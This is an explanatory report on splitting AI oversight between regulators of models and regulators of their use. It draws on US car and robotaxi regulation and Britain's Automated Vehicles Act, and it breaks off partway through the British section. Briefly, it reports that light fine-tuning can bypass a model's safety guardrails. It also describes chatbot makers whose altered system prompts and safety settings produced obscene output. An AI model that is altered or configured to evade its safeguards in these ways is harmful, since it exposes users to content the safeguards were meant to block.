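# Dividing AI oversight between regulators of the model and regulators of its use

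## What it means to regulate a product and to regulate its use

Many products have two kinds of regulator. A product regulator sets conditions on a thing before or while it is on sale, such as safety standards, approval or recall. A use regulator governs the people or firms who use it, through licences, rules of conduct and discipline. Cars, medicines and mortgages all have some version of this arrangement, and artificial intelligence is now getting one. Since 2024 several laws have placed duties on the companies that train AI models, while the agencies that already supervised banks, doctors and drivers still supervise them when they use AI. It is unsettled where one kind of authority should end and the other begin, and who should deal with a harm that falls between them.

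Cars and drivers are the simplest example. In the United States, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new cars and can order manufacturers to recall defective ones. The states test and license drivers, write the rules of the road and suspend the licences of people who break them. If a batch of cars leaves the factory with bad brakes, a recall covers all of them at once. Disciplining drivers would not help, and state licensing offices have no power over brake design. When a drunk driver runs a red light in a sound car, there is no defect to recall, so the state takes away the driver's licence, which NHTSA has no power to do.

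### Why governments split the work

Part of the reason is expertise. Judging brakes takes engineers and a test track, while judging whether a seventeen-year-old is ready to drive takes an examiner, and catching her when she speeds takes police. The two jobs also come at different times, because some risks, such as a weak cabin, can be found in a crash test before anyone buys the car, while others, such as texting at the wheel, appear only when a particular person drives it in a particular place.

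Federalism also affects who regulates a product and who regulates its use. A carmaker sells one design in fifty states, which favours a single national standard, but states had licensed drivers for decades before Congress passed a vehicle safety law. Two levels of government making law need a rule for conflicts, and in the United States that rule is preemption, under which federal law displaces state law. Preemption can keep a product standard uniform across the country, but it can also leave a subject with no rules if a federal statute bars state rules where no federal agency has written any.

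These reasons make the split look more deliberate than it often is. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a study of how American federal agencies share authority, accept that lawmakers sometimes want the expertise of several agencies, or want to make it harder for an industry to capture its regulator. They also give less flattering explanations. Each committee in Congress wants a share of any new power for the agency it oversees. Authority can also be split as a compromise. Suppose some lawmakers want strict vehicle emission standards and others want to protect established carmakers. One side would block a law that gave the job to the environmental agency alone or to the transport agency alone. Giving it to both may produce a result in between that every side prefers to doing nothing.

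Some divisions of authority arise by accident. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over vehicle emissions that potentially overlapped with NHTSA's authority over fuel economy. Such divisions last because committees, agencies and the industries they serve defend them. The existence of a division is therefore weak evidence that anyone worked out where the risks would fall.

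### Models, systems and the companies around them

The equivalent of the car is harder to identify in AI. A model is the trained AI component, before anyone builds it into a product. An AI system is a product that combines a model with an interface, instructions, tools and safeguards. In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it.

The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, that uses an AI system in its own work. The developer, the deployer or a third company may build that system on the model.

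A product's intended use is the purpose for which its maker offers it, and this often determines whether a product regulator has authority over it. A medical regulator usually has no authority over software that counts steps for fitness, but may well have authority over software that its maker offers for diagnosing a heart condition. A regulator's perimeter is the legal boundary of the activities it may supervise. A financial regulator's perimeter usually includes a bank but not the company that trained the bank's model.

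Knowledge is divided along the same lines. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which nobody has the full picture. Developers know the limits and known failures of their models but not how others will use them. Companies that adapt a model for a particular trade are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they shape it for the settings in which harm occurs. The bank at the end of the chain understands its own use best but may not know about faults that others found earlier. Commercial secrecy explains some of these gaps. In other cases the supplier does not know that it has created a risk, or the risk comes from two components interacting and appears only in use. Microsoft, a large supplier of AI, funded the research, but the paper still argues that suppliers should bear a share of responsibility that matches their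 knowledge and control, while regulated users keep the main responsibility.

### Why a general-purpose model strains the division

A car is for driving, so a product regulator knows what to test. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, because it can do many tasks and companies build it into many products. A regulator whose authority depends on intended use may therefore have no authority over the model. Even a regulator with clear authority has to decide what counts as safe enough, and an error rate that is tolerable in drafting advertisements could be dangerous in calculating drug doses.

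The model may also behave differently after it leaves the developer. A deployer, or a company building a system for deployers, can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing earlier work, that even light fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially and bypass its safety guardrails.

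Instructions can change a model's behaviour without further training. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two makers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's model, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had argued that the ability to write sexual text came with the model. The court looked instead at their changes to the system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model), their settings for the safety constraints and their design of the conversations. Both have appealed.

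Tools change what a model can do. On its own, a model can only write about a bank transfer, but an application that gives it access to a payment system can make one. Reed and colleagues stress that in such "agentic" systems the user sets the goal while the AI chooses the means, so even a careful deployer may not foresee what the system does. A product regulator that examined the model at release would not have seen any of these additions.

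### Where the model ends and the system begins

Having separate regulators for models and systems requires a way to tell the two apart. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a paper listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), points out that the EU's AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers published since 2012, included the 37 that met their criteria, and gathered more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. Definitions of "AI system" outnumbered those of "AI model" by 83 to 43. Most of the official definitions derive from documents of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which drew on a standard AI textbook. In 2019 the OECD defined a model as a representation of the system's surroundings; by 2024 it also defined a model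 as the component that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD deliberately kept liability for AI systems out of its wording, but legislators then used its vocabulary to assign legal duties.

Sun and colleagues propose a narrow definition for present-day AI, in which a model consists of "trained parameters and their architecture". The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture specifies how those numbers combine to turn an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects the parts. An element belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and is made of trained parameters.

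| Element | What it is | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts | Yes |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A small set of extra trained numbers attached to the model | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | No |
| Retrieval database | Documents that the system looks up before answering | No |
| Temperature | A setting that affects which words the model selects | No |
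| Input and output filters | Components that alter or block what goes in or comes out | In some cases, if they contain trained parameters |

Filters are hard to classify as part of either the model or the system. A filter may itself be a trained classifier, which would make it part of the model, but elsewhere the paper treats filters and guardrails as parts of the system. Developers add to the difficulty by selling the weights, filters and system prompt together as a "model".

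Sun and colleagues predict three failures where the boundary is unclear. The law may give a duty to a company that cannot carry it out. Two companies may each have to do the same compliance work. Or each may assume a duty belongs to the other, and no one enforces it. They support these predictions with a few cases and do not measure how often the failures happen. In one case, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it found no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying algorithms. OpenAI, the developer, added disclosures and user rights, and the service returned, but the company did not publicly clarify whether it had removed the data used in the earlier training. The order applied to the service, but this complaint was about the model. OpenAI controlled both, but if another firm had run the service, that firm would have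 had to answer for training it could not redo.

A clearer definition would help in such a case by showing who can comply, but it would help less with the problem of changed behaviour. Under the proposed test, a new system prompt does not change the model, however much it changes the answers. Sun and colleagues also do not claim to settle when fine-tuning produces a new model. They draw the line to make sure that an identifiable company bears each duty, and would redraw it if it stopped matching real differences in control.

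### Gaps and overlaps

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen supplies the usual vocabulary for divided authority. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) imagines a legislature that makes two choices when it assigns a field of policy to agencies. Exclusivity is the choice between giving the authority to one agency and giving it to several. Completeness is the choice between granting authority over the whole field and granting it over only part. Overlap occurs where two agencies have authority over the same ground, and what Gersen calls underlap occurs where neither does. A vague boundary can produce either, because it can leave unclear whether both agencies may act or neither may.

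Underlap concerns legal authority, but harm can go unaddressed even where a regulator has that authority. For AI, a gap has a wider meaning: a risk that no regulator has both the authority and the practical ability to address. For example, a bank supervisor may have full power over lending decisions but be unable to examine the model that scores the applicants.

Some defend overlap between regulators. Freeman and Rossi observe that if the agency responsible for offshore drilling enforces its safety standards badly, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig may still catch the fault. Others worry that each agency will leave the work to the other. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, finds that Congress deliberately made overlap an organising principle when it rebuilt financial regulation in 2010.

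A legislature might leave a boundary vague on purpose, so that agencies build up expertise to win the disputed authority. That works only if the agencies want the authority, and *Designing Agencies* itself gives examples of agencies that did not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, denied for many years that it had authority over tobacco, and the EPA denied that it had authority over greenhouse gases. A vague boundary around an expensive or unpopular problem could just as easily leave it with no regulator.

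Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies is usually the cure for the problems of shared authority. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress merged many of the agencies that dealt with domestic security into a new Department of Homeland Security, but disputes over drug investigations continued. Biber (2012), in a response to their article, likewise treats the balance between combining and dividing decisions as a permanent question. Shared authority is normal in American government. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, an article on policymaking between agencies, cites a finding that the average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies.

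Freeman and Rossi therefore put their effort into coordination, and sort the available tools into four groups:

- Consultation: one agency may or must hear another before it acts. Stronger versions require a published reply, make the other agency's advice the default, or require its consent.
- Interagency agreements: agencies sign a memorandum that divides tasks or arranges to share information. Under one from 1954, the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would act against a given party over prescription drug advertising.
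- Joint policymaking: agencies issue guidance or write a rule together. Joint rules made up 3.9% of federal rules in 2010.
- Presidential coordination: the White House aligns agencies through councils, task forces and the review of draft rules.

Agreements are the most common of these and among the weakest, since courts generally cannot enforce them. In 2006 nine federal agencies signed one to speed up permits for power lines on federal land. It had little effect. Applicants still had to deal with one agency after another, and the agencies had to negotiate a replacement in 2009. Coordination is also different from overlap, since regulators with entirely distinct powers may still need to talk to each other. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, trace harmful consequences to Congress's confusion of the two. The difference matters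 for products and their uses because responsibility for them is often divided between a federal agency and the states. A president can press two federal departments to cooperate but cannot order a state licensing board to do so.

Four questions make it possible to compare one division of authority with another:

1. What triggers each regulator's authority? It may be a sale, a stated intended use, a licence, or the type of firm involved. A trigger that suits cars may miss a general-purpose model.
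2. Who holds the information? The company that knows how a product fails may have no duty to tell the regulator of the people who use it.
3. Who can stop the harm? A recall can reach every copy of a faulty product, while suspending a licence stops one user. Sometimes the regulator that sees the harm has neither power.
4. Who answers for what falls between? The law may name a body to watch the border, or it may leave each regulator able to reply, quite correctly, that the matter belonged to someone else.

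## Cars in the United States: federal vehicle rules, state driving rules

Congress established federal vehicle regulation in 1966, when it passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The states continued to license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law, and for half a century the division between federal and state work was fairly clear. Driving software has made it less clear, first through driver assistance, which splits the driving between a person and a program, and then through driverless cars, which have no human driver.

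### Standards, defects and recalls

NHTSA writes standards, which the Act requires it to state in objective terms, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. The brake standard, for example, sets the distance within which a car must stop. NHTSA buys some cars and tests them, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale.

This system checks only what a standard covers, and no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. A car with compliant brakes, lights and seat belts can therefore go on sale with driving software that no federal agency has tested.

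NHTSA's power over defects partly fills that gap. A vehicle can meet every standard and still have a safety defect if something in its design, construction or performance creates an unreasonable risk of a crash. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate, usually through a short preliminary evaluation followed by a longer engineering analysis, and can order a recall if the company refuses one, though companies nearly always agree first. Afterwards NHTSA may open a "recall query" to check whether the remedy worked. Manufacturers usually fix software defects with an update sent over a mobile network, so a recall need not involve a trip to a garage.

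### What the 1966 Act leaves to the states

Under the Act's preemption clause, when a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if it is identical to the federal one. California, for example, cannot require shorter stopping distances than NHTSA does. The clause does not displace state standards where NHTSA has written no standard, which matters a great deal for driving software.

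Under a savings clause, complying with a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability at common law, so someone hurt by a compliant car can still sue its maker in state court.

The Supreme Court has had to reconcile the two clauses. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag to her 1987 car. Federal rules at the time deliberately let makers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a ruling in her favour would conflict with that policy and that the savings clause did not protect her claim. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a suit over a rear seat that had only a lap belt, because preserving the maker's choice had not been an important aim of the federal rule. Courts can therefore hold a carmaker to more than a federal standard requires, unless NHTSA had an important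 reason for leaving the choice to makers.

### Autopilot and the inattentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to traffic, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The engineering standards body SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), and Autopilot is a Level 2 system.

An attentive driver can correct the software's mistakes, but people tend to stop paying attention when the software drives for long stretches without making one. The combination of software and driver can therefore be dangerous even when the software works as Tesla intended and the driver is sober and properly licensed.

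At first NHTSA treated the safe use of Autopilot as the driver's responsibility. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect, noting that Autopilot required the driver's full attention. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body that investigates crashes but cannot regulate, concluded that the driver had relied too heavily on the automation and that Autopilot's design had allowed him to. It urged carmakers to confine such systems to the roads they were designed for and to find better ways of checking that drivers were paying attention.

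The NTSB was harsher in 2020, after investigating a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and into a highway barrier while the driver was probably playing a game on his phone. The NTSB blamed both the software's limits and the driver's distraction, and listed Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing cause. It also criticised NHTSA's defects office for not thoroughly examining how drivers were misusing Autopilot, and NHTSA itself for generally waiting for problems to occur.

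NHTSA had the authority to act sooner. In a 2016 enforcement bulletin, it had warned manufacturers that an automated system might be defective if it failed to allow for foreseeable misuse, including inattention.

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas drove into scenes where emergency crews were working. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

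| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of these it had been visible for at least ten. These findings show that many drivers were not watching the road. They can't be used to judge whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving, because they leave out the miles driven safely.

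In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. According to its filing, the controls on the automatic steering "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send an update that added warnings and locked drivers out of the automatic steering if they repeatedly ignored them.

The recall therefore treated drivers' inattention as a defect in the product that permitted it. This gave NHTSA a way to address a risk that came from the combination of driver and software, though the remedy was doubtful. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query, because crashes had continued in updated cars and part of the remedy was a setting that drivers had to turn on and could easily reverse.

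California had fewer tools. Its police could fine a driver for using a phone, but only one driver at a time, and often only after a crash. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a permit for autonomous vehicles, but a car with a Level 2 system doesn't need one because a human is still in charge.

So the DMV turned to its power over sellers. It licenses carmakers and dealers, and state law forbids them to advertise misleadingly. In July 2022 it accused Tesla of exaggerating what its cars could do, partly through the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the DMV ruled against Tesla and threatened to suspend the company's sales in the state for 30 days unless it changed its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV dropped the threat.

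The case took three and a half years and changed the marketing but not the software. The marketing was still part of the risk, since NHTSA had also concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

A court can divide blame for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer, which neither regulator can do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot reached down for a dropped phone and killed a young woman standing by the road. The jury held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Tesla contested the verdict. The savings clause allows such suits, but they come after the harm, and a verdict does not require a company to change its software.

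More than seven years passed between the Florida death and the Autopilot recall. NHTSA could have treated the pairing of driver and software as a possible defect from the start, but it failed to use that authority sooner.

### Treating software as the driver

A driverless car eliminates the problem of an inattentive driver, but it also lacks the person to whom most traffic law applies. Industry testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee calls it "critical" to distinguish autonomous vehicles from other technologies, starting with driver assistance, the category that includes Autopilot.

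Some of NHTSA's standards require a control within the driver's reach or a warning light in the driver's view. Google was planning a car with no steering wheel or pedals and asked how those rules would apply, so NHTSA had to decide who the driver was. In a letter of 4 February 2016, NHTSA's chief counsel replied that for this design the agency would treat the self-driving system as the driver. The chief counsel reasoned that if no occupant could drive the car, it was more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

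The letter could turn a rule about what the driver must see into a rule about what information the software must receive, but it could not remove the brake standard's requirement for a foot-operated control. For rules of that kind, Google would need an exemption or a change in the standard.

Both have taken about ten years. By law, NHTSA may exempt a limited number of vehicles from a standard, generally up to 2,500 per manufacturer in any twelve months. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in 2026, for the first time, NHTSA used this power to allow the commercial deployment of robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. The exemption went to Zoox, which Amazon owns. It was one of five parts of a package that NHTSA announced on 30 July, according to Holland & Knight (2026), the law firm where Fischer works.

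In June 2026 NHTSA also proposed to stop requiring manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles. That would help Tesla introduce the Cybercab, a robotaxi it hopes to deploy without human controls, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's head, said the agency would keep the same performance requirements and remove the parts that dictate a design. The car would still have to stop within the required distance, but it would not need a pedal.

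The Google letter concerned federal vehicle standards and could not make software a driver under a state's traffic code. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. It belonged to Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and, like Google, is owned by Alphabet. A city can send a parking fine to a vehicle's owner, but California officers wrote tickets for moving violations to drivers, and the department said its citation books had no box for "robot". The officers reported the incident to Waymo and let the car go.

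### California's notice of noncompliance

California had already passed a law to deal with this, Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It allows police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company responsible for the driving system. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. An officer sees what looks like a traffic violation. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
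2. The officer leaves the notice in the car, where the company keeps the registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to an address that the company has given to emergency services.
3. If the driving reasonably seemed to put someone in danger, the officer may mark the notice for priority review.
4. The company passes the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it as a priority.
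5. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit for driverless testing or deployment.

Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no fine for the violation itself. The procedure's only penalty is for failing to pass the notice on. The notice mainly gets information to the DMV, which can then use its powers over the permit. News outlets have nonetheless described the procedure as giving police the power to cite the companies, as in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

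That leaves little between doing nothing and threatening a company's whole business. A driver who runs a red light pays a fine and may get points on their licence, so the penalty grows with the number of offences. But a fine that a driver would notice would mean little to Alphabet. A robotaxi's illegal turn is also more informative than a person's, because it may reveal a fault in thousands of cars running the same software.

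The procedure is weak because the DMV relies on the company to forward police complaints against it. The deadlines and the threat to the company's permit are meant to make it do so. The procedure also does not include sending a copy to NHTSA.

The new rules also cover emergencies. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also mark out an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a company may face permit restrictions or a suspension if its vehicles break this rule.

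A company can obey these driving rules only if it has staff who can answer the calls and software that can redirect a fleet. A state rule about conduct at an accident scene is therefore partly a rule about the product's design.

### Waymo's construction zones

Both regulators dealt with the same fault in 2026, when Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks. On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' ability to identify planned closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off closed lanes. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

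In its defect filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to its software, which had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car misjudged the kind of trade-off that drivers make constantly.

On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the "5th Generation Automated Driving System" in 3,871 vehicles. Federal law counts the system as a piece of vehicle equipment. Waymo owned every car affected, so it had no customers to notify or dealers to instruct. It began sending out new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one.

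Waymo reported that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) dates the return to late July.

The remedy did not prevent further incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The DMV cited an incident in which three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Around the same time, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

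On 11 November the DMV amended Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It found that their freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, despite earlier restrictions and corrections. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the freeway.

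The DMV's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, that meant Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles. On 19 November, eight days after the ban, Waymo filed a second federal recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles across both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a full remedy.

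The state ban and the federal recall had thus both kept the cars off certain roads. With an ordinary car, a recall changes the machine and a traffic rule limits where people may drive it. When the maker also owns the car and controls where it goes, a recall can also keep it off certain roads.

The two regulators still place the burden of proof differently. In a recall, the company chooses a remedy and can put its cars back on the road without first persuading NHTSA that the remedy works, though NHTSA can check later. Under the DMV's order, the cars stay off the freeway until the company satisfies the DMV. After the summer's failed update, that is a considerable advantage of the permit. But a recall binds the company in every state, whereas the pause outside California began as Waymo's own decision.

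Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. Potter cites the company's own figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, notes that studies comparing automated vehicles with human drivers vary in scope and results. If Waymo is right, a ban could do some harm by sending passengers back to human drivers. But a low average crash rate does not protect a road worker standing behind cones, and the DMV restricted Waymo only on the kind of road where the fault kept recurring. Waymo's cars still give more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

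California had used its permits this way before. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise's federal recall of 950 vehicles came in November, so the state again acted first.

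### Each regulator on the other's ground

California's permit formally governs who may operate on its roads, but in practice it also regulates how the driving system itself behaves. A company must certify that its system is designed to detect and respond to road situations in compliance with the state's traffic code. The November order adds what amounts to a performance test on one subject, run by the DMV. The state asks roughly the same of the system as it does of a person applying for a first driver's licence, except that the result applies to a whole fleet.

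The DMV does not control the software, but permission to operate is valuable enough that a company will change the software to keep it. This works best when one company builds the system, owns the cars and runs the service. If private owners bought driverless cars from many makers, restricting a maker's permit would stop owners who had done nothing wrong from using their cars, and the state would have to decide what an owner who never drives is responsible for. Britain has tried to settle such questions in advance by creating new legal roles in statute.

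NHTSA has been moving the other way, from regulating the vehicle towards regulating how it drives. Morrison said in July 2026 that the agency wanted to identify "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them. He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA will start by asking for comments on minimum performance standards, before it drafts any rule.

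A driving examiner can judge whether a learner merged too cautiously. NHTSA cannot easily do that, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Morrison said that a manufacturer must be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. That standard suits a braking test on a dry track, but it is harder to apply to the fault described in Waymo's filing, where the software recognised several hazards and ranked them wrongly. A fixed set of test scenes might also reward a company for training on them. If NHTSA makes the tests precise enough for self-certification, they may miss the unusual situations that caused the trouble in 2026.

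The agency has also taken up complaints that local police and fire departments once handled. In a letter in early July 2026, Morrison called on developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing emergency crews. He later said that crews arriving at a scene are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". A human driver who blocks a fire engine is told to move and perhaps ticketed, but a car with nobody inside may need a technical fix, which is why a federal vehicle regulator became involved.

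### The 2026 strategy and the question of preemption

On 3 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, published an automated vehicle strategy for the period to 2030. Its *America Leads* (2026) page presents the strategy as a "unified approach". According to Fischer's summary, the strategy keeps the old division between NHTSA and the states. The department calls the relationship "increasingly complementary" and notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect. The strategy is guidance and creates no new legal duties.

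NHTSA was already treating traffic violations this way. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a feature of its Full Self-Driving software let them roll slowly through stop signs. A year later it recalled more than 360,000, partly because the same software could drive them through intersections unlawfully. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its system because its cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, which state law prohibits. The company reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

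The school-bus case also shows that recognising a violation as a defect does not fix it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles after many reports of cars passing stopped buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

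NHTSA can use violations as evidence of defects only if it learns of them. Its standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, which leaves out a car that drives through a line of cones and hits nothing. California's notices cover such events, but they go to the DMV. NHTSA is free to ask for them, though "complementary" regulators would do better with a routine exchange. Traffic laws also differ between states, so the same manoeuvre may be an offence in one and legal in another. The federal highway agency is working on putting traffic rules into a form that software can read, which would make those differences easier to handle but would not remove them.

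The promise to leave the division alone also binds only the department, and perhaps only while it supports the policy. Congress could change the division. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems unless their rules matched federal ones. States would have kept their powers over licensing, registration and traffic law, except where they used them to restrict design or performance unreasonably. The bill died in the Senate. In January 2026 Representative Bob Latta reused the name for the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a bill on NHTSA's authority over vehicles with automated driving systems.

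Companies that want national rules argue that they cannot sensibly build one product to suit fifty regulators. This is a good argument for uniform rules on sensors and brakes, but a weaker one for uniform limits on where cars may go, which Waymo already varies from city to city. It also depends on there being a federal rule to replace the state ones. If Congress had passed a law like the 2017 bill before NHTSA had written any driving standard, that law could have removed the basis for California's freeway ban. It could also have left the recall as the main safeguard, although the first recall had not solved the problem. Congress faces much the same choice over state laws on AI in general.

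Federal law could also preempt state rules without a new bill. The 1966 clause currently does little to restrain California because no federal standard covers how software should drive through roadworks. If NHTSA turns its behavioural competencies into a binding standard, states will be able to keep only identical standards for that aspect of performance. Waymo could then argue that the DMV may not demand more proof about construction zones than NHTSA does. The DMV could reply that it sets no standard for vehicles and only decides who may operate on its roads. Because the November order fits both descriptions, the courts would have to choose between them.

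## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: roles written for cars that drive themselves

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives one minister, the Secretary of State for Transport, most of the power over both vehicles and their operators. A dispute over whether California's freeway ban regulates the vehicle or its operator would therefore matter much less in Britain. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, before any company was running self-driving cars in Great Britain at scale, so it had to decide in advance who would be responsible for what. The Act creates three roles: a company responsible for how the car drives, a person in the driving seat who need not watch the road, and an operator that oversees journeys with nobody in that seat.

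### The Law Commissions' reasoning

The design comes from a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. Their joint report of January 2022 distinguished sharply between cars that assist a driver and cars that drive themselves. According to Mondaq's *Adapting road safety to autonomous vehicles*, a car does not count as self-driving if its user has to respond in time to events on the road. A car can still count if it sometimes needs the user to take over, provided it makes a clear request and allows enough time.

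Tesla's Autopilot would fail this test because its driver has to watch the road. Such systems remain legal as driver assistance, with the driver responsible, so the Act does not prevent the inattention behind the Autopilot crashes. But it reserves certain terms for authorised vehicles and restricts marketing that is likely to confuse people about what a car can do. In its case against Tesla, California's DMV could rely only on a general ban on misleading advertising.

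If a car passes the test, the person in the seat is allowed to look away, so it would be unfair to prosecute them for missing a red light. The Commissions therefore proposed to make a company responsible. They also wanted a regulator to handle most failings without the criminal courts, because prosecutions can be expensive, slow and uncertain, as the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains. In the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, the regulator's first task is to work with the company so that the fault does not recur. That makes sense because, while a fine may make one driver more careful, a software fault can recur in every car that shares it until the company corrects it.

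People injured by a self-driving car do not have to wait for a regulator to establish the cause before they are compensated. The Scottish Law Commission notes that under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim directly, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

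### Who answers for what

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the software developer. This entity has general responsibility for keeping the car able to drive safely and legally, and is listed in a public register. It must be of good repute, competent and financially sound. The Department for Transport wants it to have enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties.

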